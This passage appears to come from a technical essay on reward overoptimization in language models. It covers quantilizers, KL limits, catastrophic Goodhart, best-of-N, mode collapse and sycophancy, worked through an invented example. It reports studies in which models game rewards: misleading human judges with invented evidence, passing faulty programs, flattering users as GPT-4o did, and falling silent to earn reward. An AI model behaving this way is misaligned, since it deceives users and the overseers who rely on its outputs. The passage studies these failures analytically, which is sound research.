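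The quantilizer and the approval-conditioned distribution are identical when verdicts are fixed and q equals the overall approval rate, but they differ when approval is graded. The table ranks the five responses by approval rate.

| q | Share of E | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.76 |
| .5225 | 1.9% | 5.98 |
| .25 | 4% | 7.04 |
| .10 | 10% | 6.30 |
| .02 | 50% | 3.50 |
| .01 | 100% | 0 |

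At q = .5225, the quantilizer has the same guarantee as conditioning and a higher quality (5.98 against 5.59), because it drops D. Its best setting also beats every member of the s^n family. But the curve has the same shape, and a developer who set q at .01 would get only E.

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal under a limit on worst-case harm. Suppose the score leaves out some harm, and the developer knows only that this harm is never negative and averages at most k under the base distribution. If a strategy makes some response t times as likely as it is under the base distribution, the strategy's average hidden harm could reach t × k, because all of the harm might come from that response. To guarantee an average of at most k/q, the developer must therefore cap every response at 1/q times its base probability. The strategy with the highest average score under that cap raises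 the top-scoring responses to the cap and drops the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

It matters a great deal whether the score omits anything besides hidden costs. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) splits true performance into the score and an unscored remainder, and assumes that the remainder averages at least −k over human demonstrations.

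| What the unscored remainder can be | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative, without limit | Quantilizer | its average score − k/q |
| At worst −c, but good without limit | Maximizer or imitator, whichever is higher | highest score − c, or average demonstration score − k |
| Good or bad without limit | Imitator | average demonstration score − k |

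The guarantee can fail when actions have unscored benefits, because those benefits can offset unscored costs in the average. For example, people might often do something slightly harmful and occasionally do something enormously valuable, so their average outcome looks fine. A quantilizer could keep the harmful actions and drop the valuable one.

Even in the first case, a smaller q is not always better. Going from q = .5 to q = .25 doubles the term for hidden harm from 2k to 4k, so the average score has to rise by more than 2k for the change to be worthwhile. If the top-scoring actions score only slightly better than ordinary ones, the developer should imitate.

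### Testing quantilizers

Carey tried the idea on three simulated tasks, each with a score that differed from the real aim. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach a finish line quickly, but the score rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a robot should move forward without falling, but the score measures how far it leans forward. Video Pinball uses the game's own score, but Carey penalized a trick in which the player traps the ball between two bumpers and lets it bounce indefinitely.

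Reinforcement learning agents exploited the score in all three tasks. The car sat on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Carey's quantilizers, trained to imitate only the top-scoring demonstrations, did better than these agents on the real aim of each task.

Quantilizers rarely did better than plain imitation. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q = .01 clearly did. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator, even though Video Pinball was the one task where Taylor's guarantee applied. A shortage of data may be part of the reason. The top 1% is about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper demonstrations but only four of the 380 pinball games, and the guarantee applies to the ideal distribution, not to a network trained on four examples of it.

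Language models make quantilizing easy, since a developer can draw many samples and keep one of the best. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this may not achieve much. A system needs about 1/q samples to gain log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so a thousand samples give about 10 bits and a million give about 20. Training a larger model may well be a more efficient way to get better answers.

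The post also argues that any gain in power brings an equal loss of safety. When q is small, the system picks responses that the base model rarely gives. These might come from a brilliant simulated biologist or a simulated AI pretending to be one. One commenter replied that a quantilizer is supposed to be safer than a direct maximizer, not safer than its own base model, and thought an unsafe base model was the bigger worry.

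The guarantee requires only a finite average hidden cost under the base model, although another commenter said that it disappears if hidden costs have no upper limit. But nobody can estimate that average from samples if most of it comes from disasters too rare to appear in them. MIRI lists other weaknesses, including poor behaviour in repeated games and a strong dependence on the choice of base distribution.

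### What a KL budget leaves open

A penalty or limit on KL divergence protects less than a cap on each response's probability, because KL is an average and a model can concentrate all of the allowed divergence on one response. The approval-conditioned distribution in the example has a KL divergence of 0.16 and gives E 1.8% of the time. Another model with the same KL divergence could give E about 10% of the time if it kept the other responses in their original proportions.

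*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how bad overoptimization can get. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The paper's result depends on the tail of the reward distribution, which describes how quickly extreme rewards become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a reward exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

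Suppose a model shifts its probability so that rewards above t occur with probability 10/t. This raises the average reward by about 10 or more, whatever t is. The table shows the KL divergence this shift requires for heavy-tailed and light-tailed reward distributions.

| t | Probability of a reward above t | KL if the base chance is 1/t³ | KL if the base chance is e^−t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
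| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the model can get the same gain for almost no KL by aiming at ever rarer and more extreme rewards. If those extremes are errors in the reward, true quality hardly improves, since the model behaves like the base model nearly all the time. With a light tail, the KL needed for that gain stays near 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit.

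Switching from a KL penalty to conditioning on a high score doesn't remove the problem. Under slightly stronger assumptions, they show that raising the required score eventually brings average quality back to the base model's level when errors are heavy-tailed and independent. Conditioning on a labeler's approval is safer in this respect, because an approval rate can't exceed 1 and so has no extreme values. But E shows that a bounded reward isn't a full defence.

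The researchers tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of texts with two open models, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. However, they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

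### Staying close to an imitator

A KL budget also measures distance from the base model, but a developer wants the model to stay close to people the developer trusts. Cohen and colleagues point out that a model can be close to an imitator of those people and infinitely far from the people. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but the imitator, trained on limited data, gives it a probability of 0.5%. An agent that matches the imitator takes the action 0.5% of the time and has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.005, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite.

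Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours short ones. One explanation is that people act normally until some new kind of event occurs and then pursue maximum reward. Until the event happens, this fits the data as well as the true explanation, so the imitator can't rule it out and only gives it less weight for being longer. If the extra clause takes 20 bits to describe, an agent can switch to maximizing reward after the event while adding only about 14 nats in total to its KL divergence from the imitator, however long it acts. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

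Cohen and colleagues trained a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student, another copy of Mixtral, replied in a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When the training allowed a KL divergence of 20 nats from the original model over a 256-token conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing back. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns, after which silence was the predictable way to continue. GPT-3.5 compared the conversations and preferred the original model's 89% of the time. A limit of 10 nats led to the same behaviour less consistently.

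The experiment supports part of the theory, because the agent exploited silence, a simple pattern that an imitator doesn't rule out. It didn't test the claim that strategies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general. The result suggests that developers should measure KL over a whole conversation, since a small amount per token can still allow a permanent change early on.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action 10%, 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. When the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. As long as the set contains the true model, an agent is at least as far from the imitator as from the person, so limiting its distance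 from the imitator also limits its distance from the person.

Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model, and it might ask for help too often to be useful. Until someone does, the guarantee for conditioning has the same gap as the KL budget, because 1/A is also relative to a base model that only approximates people.

### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Since human judgments are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the large model. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the large model's score, which they call the gold reward.

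The gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)
reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d).

Here a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 samples and then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

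Larger proxy reward models and more data to train them raised the peak gold reward. Larger language models gained less from optimization but overoptimized about as much. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given KL distance and had an effect similar to stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-N to reach the same proxy score, so equal KL distances don't mean equal optimization.

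Errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality shouldn't make the gold reward fall, but it fell anyway. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the score is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling responses whose scores the noise happened to raise, even though the noise averages to zero.

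Methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for response length didn't stop the win rates from declining and may have made the decline worse.

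Each of these experiments leaves out one of two errors, either the proxy mispredicting what labelers would say or the labelers misjudging what is good. Gao and colleagues measured only the first, because they defined their gold model as correct. The invented example contains only the second, because its developer knows every approval rate exactly. A real system has both, so the measured curves probably understate the problem.

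### How much optimization the data can support

More recent work asks how far a developer can safely go with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the attainable gain that is roughly proportional to

√(min(ln M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. In their model, choosing a response is like choosing the largest of many random draws from a bell curve, and comparisons reveal nothing about draws that nobody compared. Once K exceeds ln M, the extra budget can't buy any more true reward, and a developer who spends it risks overoptimizing.

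The safe budget therefore grows slowly. Doubling the data adds about 0.7 nats, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. When labels had no noise, the formula fitted the best gold reward well, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the square-root form.

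Best-of-N has a similar limit. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) bound how far it falls short of a good comparison policy by the sum of two terms. One is proportional to 1/N and the other to √N × ε, where ε is the reward model's typical error on base responses. Drawing more samples raises the chance of including a good response, but also the chance of including one that the reward model badly misjudges. An error on a response with a probability of 1% barely changes ε, yet that response has a 63% chance of appearing among 100 samples. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the second term does grow this way.

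Their alternative penalizes the chi-squared divergence instead of KL. The resulting target is

p0(y) × max(0, r(y) − λ) / beta,

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's weight now grows in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. With the approval rate as the reward and beta equal to A, λ is 0 and the target is the approval-conditioned distribution, which agrees with Russo's result about one round of filtering. With beta = .1, the chi-squared target in the example earns 73% approval and gives E 4.2% of the time. The KL-regularized optimum with about the same approval gives E 7.5% of the time.

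Huang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using up to 8,192 samples from a small model. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the model's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
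| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Best-of-N hurt performance with the weakest reward model but did at least as well as the new method with the strongest two. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers picked its best beta but left N at its maximum. A developer who could tune N might have avoided the loss.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) calculates the highest reward that any method can reach for a given KL divergence. Best-of-N came close to this limit on summarization and safety tasks, while PPO, GRPO and DPO (a method that trains directly on comparisons) fell well short. But the paper measured the same reward that the methods were optimizing, and gaining more of it per unit of KL helps only if that reward is accurate.

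If a reward model overrates a response by an amount error, the KL-regularized optimum multiplies that response's weight by exp(error/beta), so the same error does far more damage when beta is small.

### Better rewards, fresh labels and early stopping

Defenders of maximizing can accept all of this and answer that developers should correct the reward and stop optimizing in time. The table from Huang and colleagues supports them, since a good enough reward model made thousands of samples safe to use. Developers can also average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging removes errors that vary randomly between models, but not errors the models share. Averaging would not help with E, because nearly every labeler approves it.

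Fresh labels address a different weakness, which is that training shifts the model's responses away from those the reward model learned from. A developer can collect new judgments and train a new reward model at intervals during training. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k such stages adds b × d × ln k to the final gold reward, where b is the constant from their formula. This helps most when the reward model is extrapolating badly. If labelers are wrong about E, new labels will contain the same error.

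Early stopping works against both kinds of error if someone can tell when to stop. In the example, stopping after five rounds gives a quality of 6.00, better than the 5.59 from one round of imitation. Approval rates can't show when to stop, because they keep rising to 95% as quality collapses. The developer needs a more careful judge, but only to check a small number of responses. An expert who checked 100 responses after ten rounds would expect to find about 19 copies of E.

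## What each target does when labelers approve mediocre outputs

Labelers may approve mediocre responses because they accept anything adequate, judge carelessly, like what sounds familiar, or overlook a mistake. For each of these errors, the table gives different approval rates for the five responses in the invented example. The base probabilities and true qualities stay the same.

| Labelers' error | A: adequate | B: good | C: excellent but unusual | D: bad | E: persuasive but wrong |
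|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bar | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Noise | 50% | 62% | 74% | 32% | 20% |
| Taste for the familiar | 80% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Fooled labelers | 60% | 80% | 70% | 10% | 95% |

The last row repeats the original approval rates. The next table shows the average true quality each target would reach. The base model's average is 4.76.

| Labelers' error | Conditioned on approval | KL-regularized optimum, beta = .1 | Reward maximizer |
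|---|---|---|---|
| Low bar | 5.68 | 5.68 | anything from 0 to 9 |
| Noise | 5.24 | 6.80 | 9 |
| Taste for the familiar | 5.31 | 5.10 | 5 |
| Fooled labelers | 5.59 | 5.71 | 0 |

When labelers approve mediocre outputs, they reject only D, and A makes up two thirds of what they approve. The four approved responses tie for the highest reward, so the maximizer could give any of them, including E. Adding a KL penalty makes it give them in the base model's proportions, which is the same result as conditioning. Improving on that result would require finer judgments from the labelers.

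The noisy labelers judge accurately 60% of the time, approving a response of quality 7 with probability .7, and toss a coin the other 40%. C still has the highest approval rate, so the maximizer always gives it and loses no quality to the noise. Imitation gives D 16% of the time because labelers often approve it by accident. The coin tosses lower imitation's average quality by about a third of a point, from 5.58.

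Labelers who prefer familiar outputs like A best, so the maximizer always produces A. Conditioning does slightly better on average, but it cuts C's share from 4% to 1.4%.

Maximizing depends only on which response ranks first. Labelers can misjudge the other responses without changing the result, as long as none of them moves into first place, but a single error that puts the wrong response first determines the output. Conditioning weights responses in proportion to their approval, so a single judgment, good or bad, has little effect. Its average quality stays between 5.24 and 5.68 in all four cases, while the maximizer's ranges from 0 to 9.

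Real labelers make different errors on different prompts. As long as they were fooled on less than 40% of prompts and merely noisy on the rest, maximizing would produce higher average quality than imitating. A developer who considers a persuasive falsehood much worse than an unhelpful answer would set that limit lower.

### Low standards

The simplest remedy is for labelers to apply a stricter standard. If they also rejected A, conditioning would reach an average quality of 7.04, even with E still being approved. The approved share would fall from 75% to 25%, so each approved example would take three times as many samples. But a stricter standard helps only if labelers can recognize which responses meet it. With the fooled labelers, a developer who kept only responses with an approval rate above 90% would keep only E.

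Labelers who would approve both A and C may still be able to say which is better. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether comparisons between mediocre responses can improve a model that already writes better ones. They took a standard set of comparisons and removed every response written by a model about as strong as the ones they planned to train. They then trained two versions of each of two Llama models, one by imitating the preferred responses and the other by DPO on the comparisons. DPO aims at the KL-regularized optimum for the reward the comparisons imply. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

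| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Imitating the preferred responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the comparisons | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Imitation made both models worse because it taught them to write like weaker models. DPO used the same preferred responses and made both models slightly better.

This is a harsh test of imitation, since conditioning on approval would draw on the model's own responses. In a second experiment, closer to that setup, Geng and colleagues had the 8B model answer 50,000 prompts and paired its answers with the 3B model's. Training the larger model to imitate its own answers lowered its score from 63.9 to 62.7, while training it to prefer them to the smaller model's raised it to 64.3. Reversing the preferences lowered the score to 63.2, so the gain came from the direction of the comparisons. But the model imitated unfiltered answers,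 so the experiment doesn't show what imitating only approved ones would do.

The method also worked at a larger scale. Tülu 3 used strong models to write responses and GPT-4o to score them, and the scoring cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from a 3B model with answers from a 1.5B model and always marked the 3B model's answer as better. The resulting 8B model matched Tülu 3 on eleven benchmarks.

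A model trained on comparisons can learn that more of a feature is better without learning how much is enough. In another test, the researchers counted bold section headings, treating more headings as better. The untrained model wrote 5.9 per response. After imitating responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. This is overoptimization because headings aren't what users really want. If they were, the result would be a success.

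Ratings can also distinguish good responses from adequate ones, and they keep information that a comparison loses. When a labeler compares two excellent answers, DPO trains the model away from one of them. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) instead trains on one rated response at a time. It replaces each raw score with the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. This makes the total Z_beta in the formula for the KL-regularized optimum equal to beta × (exp(1/beta) − 1), so the developer doesn't need a second response to cancel it out.

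On LeetCode programming problems, where the raw score is the share of tests a program passes, the starting model averaged 20.9%. Imitation, by fine-tuning on correct programs, lowered this to 18.8%, while DPO raised it to 30.2% and the new method to 32.7%. Because the training programs were correct, a lenient approval standard can't explain imitation's result. In conversation tasks, the new method favoured long answers less than DPO did, as did a method that compares pairs of responses but uses the size of the gap between their scores. DPO's stronger preference for long answers therefore seems to come more from reducing scores to a win or loss than from comparing responses.

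A rubric can raise standards by making explicit the criteria a response should meet. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among the best responses matters most for reinforcement learning, as one would expect if the target depends on what ranks first. The paper measured how often rubric scores predicted a stronger judge's preferences. Among high-scoring responses, rubrics written from the prompt alone were right 40.3% of the time. Refining them with four pairs of excellent responses raised this to 49.2%, so they still failed to predict about half of the judge's choices. The refinement helped less among low-scoring responses, where accuracy rose from 66.2% to 68.9%.

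### Demonstrators who settle for acceptable

People who demonstrate a task also settle for less than their best. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from Herbert Simon's theory that people facing hard decisions look for an option that is good enough. A novice who lands a simulated spacecraft without crashing may be content with a slow and jerky landing. A model that copies such landings will also land slowly and jerkily.

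Their method tries to beat each demonstration on every measured cost, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation. The training penalty for one demonstration is

Σ max(0, α_k × (f_k(model) − f_k(demonstration)) + 1),

where f_k is the kth cost and α_k sets how large a margin the model needs. Suppose both α's are 1 and a demonstration ends 2 metres from the pad with a rotation of 3. A landing with costs of 1 and 2 has no penalty. A landing with costs of 1 and 4 has a penalty of 2, because it is worse on rotation.

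If the model does better than a demonstrator on every cost, that demonstrator should accept the result however they weigh the costs, so the method doesn't need to infer the weights. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm instead matches the demonstrators' average, so some demonstrators may find the result worse than their own attempt.

The costs are hard to list for language models. A smaller distance from the landing pad is always better for a spacecraft, but hardly any measurable property of a text is always better in smaller amounts. If a developer left truth off the list, E could beat every honest answer.

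### Noisy judgments

People often disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response 68% of the time. We would expect the same rate if people independently picked their usual favourite with 80% probability on both days.

A maximizer can tolerate a lot of noise, but only if the developer collects enough judgments to identify which response ranks first. With 20 judgments each on B and C from the noisy labelers above, C scores higher than B about three quarters of the time. With 100 each, this rises to 96%. Since C makes up only 4% of the base model's responses, a developer who labeled random samples would need about 2,500 of them to collect 100 judgments on C. A reward model reduces the number of judgments needed by learning from similar responses to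 other prompts.

Repeated judgments help conditioning differently, by filtering out accidental approvals. If the developer keeps a response only when most of nine noisy labelers approve it, average quality rises from 5.24 to 5.77, mainly because D rarely gets a majority by accident. Voting doesn't correct errors that labelers share. With the labelers who prefer familiar responses, a majority vote raises the average only from 5.31 to 5.42, and C's share falls from 1.4% to 0.1%.

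It is unclear whether comparisons or ratings are less noisy, and much of the recent evidence comes from language models acting as judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found comparisons considerably more reliable than rubric scores. But the judges favoured whichever response came first by 8.6 percentage points, more than the typical difference between the systems they were comparing. A developer can cancel this bias by showing each pair in both orders.

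Judgments between similar responses are harder to correct. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two GPT models gave pairs of responses average scores that differed by less than 0.4 on a ten-point scale. When the models had to choose between the responses, they still picked winners, and often picked a different one when asked again. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that judges are also more likely to reward assertiveness and length when they compare responses, and that they penalize poor answers more consistently when they rate each response separately.

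One option is to discard close comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on comparisons where people had rated one response much better than the other, because weaker preferences were too inconsistent. This removes noise, but it may also remove the judgments that separate a good response from an excellent one, which a developer needs if their labelers approve mediocre outputs.

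### A taste for the familiar

More judgments can't correct a preference that most labelers share. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people systematically favour typical text, partly because it is easier to read and partly because people tend to like what they have seen before. They write the inferred reward as

r(x,y) = true usefulness + α × ln p0(y|x),

plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. If α is positive, labelers prefer the more typical of two equally useful responses.

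To measure α, they took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that human raters had scored as equally correct, and checked whether the response more likely under a base model got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A response's chance of getting the higher rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when its relative likelihood went from one standard deviation below average to one above. In four other datasets, the preferred response was the more likely one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, although AI models had supplied some of those preferences.

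Some of this effect may not be bias. Of two equally correct responses, one can be clear and the other clumsy, and clumsy text tends to be less probable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, though the most probable text tends to be poor too.

With this reward, the KL-regularized optimum is proportional to

p0^γ × exp(true usefulness / beta), where γ = 1 + α/beta.

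An exponent above 1 makes common responses more common. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent γ is 6.7. If the base model gives one of two equally useful jokes twice as often as the other, the optimal policy gives it 104 times as often. This would produce mode collapse even with perfect training and a perfectly estimated reward.

The calculation probably overstates the effect for longer responses. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. With beta = 0.1, γ is 1.06, so a ratio of 2 to 1 becomes only 2.1 to 1. The bias is real if their data are typical, but these figures suggest that it causes severe collapse only when responses are short or beta is very small.

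Conditioning on approval reproduces the same labeler preference without amplifying it. If the logarithm of the approval rate includes the term α × ln p0, then p0 is raised to the power 1 + α in the approval-conditioned distribution, and α is not divided by beta. Each further round of filtering adds another α to the exponent, so filtering many times restores the amplification.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that such effects persist as preference data grows. Replacing people with AI judges may not help much either. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, AI judges that seem to prefer their own writing actually prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

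Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to change the prompt rather than the labels. When asked five times for a joke about cars, one model told the same joke about a fork in the road each time. They instead asked for five jokes in a single reply, each with its probability. In creative writing, such prompts made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompts did and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity, though less capable models sometimes wrote worse answers. The method makes unusual answers like C available again, but someone with better taste than the labelers still has to choose them.

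### Errors that labelers miss

Outputs like E are more dangerous because the labelers who approve them believe they are right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests for this problem in trained models. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. The researchers first trained each model to imitate human answers or programs, then used PPO to maximize a reward designed to resemble human judgment. For the stories, they tried one reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments and another on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on the two simplest tests for each problem.

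They then paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. The table shows changes in percentage points from the imitation-trained model to the reward-trained one.

| Task | People's approval | People's errors | Approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | +6.0 | +15.6 | +24.1 |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | +7.4 | +23.5 |
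| Programs | +14.3 | +14.4 | +18.3 |

Correctness barely changed. The reward-trained models learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. This looks like a move towards E. Because reward training started from a model trained to imitate, the result directly compares the same model before and after reward maximization.

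The set-up has serious flaws, however. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code for their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and found that the reward models never saw the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained saw only the opening of each story, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they repeated the training, the model ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time.

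They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result to the missing text, but their own control only partly supports this. When they cut the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the model still didn't trade accuracy for reward. So the full story explains the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the reasoning step may explain why the reward hacking disappeared. They also tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

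Together, the two studies suggest that maximizing reward encourages persuasion when the judge can't check the answer and the model can't find it. When both have the information they need, being right is an easier way to earn reward than persuading the judge. The original figures are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models.

### Agreement and flattery

Labelers may also approve a response because it agrees with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how this preference passes into a trained model. Let g be 1 if a response endorses a false belief in the user's prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The KL-regularized optimum changes the probability of endorsement by

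Cov(g, exp(r/beta)) / Z_beta,

with the covariance taken over the base model's responses. Endorsement becomes more common if endorsing responses have a higher average value of exp(r/beta) than correcting ones. The change is also proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the base model's probability of endorsing the belief, so a base model that almost never endorses it is largely protected.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, whether the reward favours agreement or correction depends on the average log-odds, not on how many comparisons agreement wins. Suppose labelers choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds of agreement are then −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction even though agreement usually wins.

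Shapira and colleagues measured this lean in publicly available reward models. For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30 to 40% of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average than the corrections. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, which were the majority.

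After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the deployed model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, so the updated model was trained to maximize an inferred reward. The company believes that a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

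A small change in weights can have this effect by changing which answer ranks first. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. The maximizer gives the honest answer until the thumbs signal has a third of the total weight, then switches entirely to the flattering one.

OpenAI had evidence against the update before launch. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, so the company began releasing it, then started withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help with flattery that people come to regret, but not with false beliefs that they never recognize as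 false.

The case is weak evidence that imitation would have done better, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not train a comparison model to imitate the approved responses. Conditioning on a thumbs-up would still have made flattery more common, but by a factor of at most one divided by the overall approval rate. If users approved 80% of responses, a flattering response could become at most 1.25 times as common.

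Users who rate answers to their own questions may be especially prone to this error, because they may believe the mistake in their question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become less sycophantic when someone other than the prompt's writer judges the response. They have not tested this, but developers who hire labelers could easily make the change. It isn't possible with a thumbs-up button, because the user who wrote the prompt also rates the response.

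They also derive the smallest penalty that, when subtracted from the reward for responses that endorse false beliefs, keeps endorsement from rising above the base model's level. If we treat E as the response to penalize, with the approval rate as the reward and beta = 0.1, the penalty is 0.275. It reduces E's share from 13.7% to 1% and raises average quality from 5.71 to 6.55. To apply such a penalty, a developer has to know which beliefs are false and detect when a response endorses them, and strong optimization could exploit the detector's mistakes.

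*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers remove one shortcut to reward, optimization tends to shift to others. It cites work in which two ways of removing a preference for length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people had good reason to want a longer answer.

### Labelers who know more

Expert labelers are the most direct remedy for E. They help far more when the developer maximizes, because rejecting E moves the maximizer to B but barely changes the result of conditioning. Experts also have less to check when the developer maximizes, since only the highest-ranked responses affect the maximizer.

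Experts can't make up for what the judging task leaves out, such as time. The story questions that fooled Wen and colleagues' evaluators had reliable answers because three to five people had read each story without a time limit. More time might have helped the evaluators as much as more expertise. Experts can also share a preference for familiar answers, in which case C would still lose to a more conventional one.

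AI assistance could give ordinary labelers some of the same advantages. An assistant might find the passage that contradicts an argument, or run a program on difficult inputs that a person wouldn't think of. This should help most with errors that a labeler would recognize once they were pointed out. It would help less when the labeler's standards are low, since the labeler already sees that A is only adequate and approves it anyway. An assistant trained to earn labelers' approval might also learn to persuade them, so its developer would need some way to reward it for being right.
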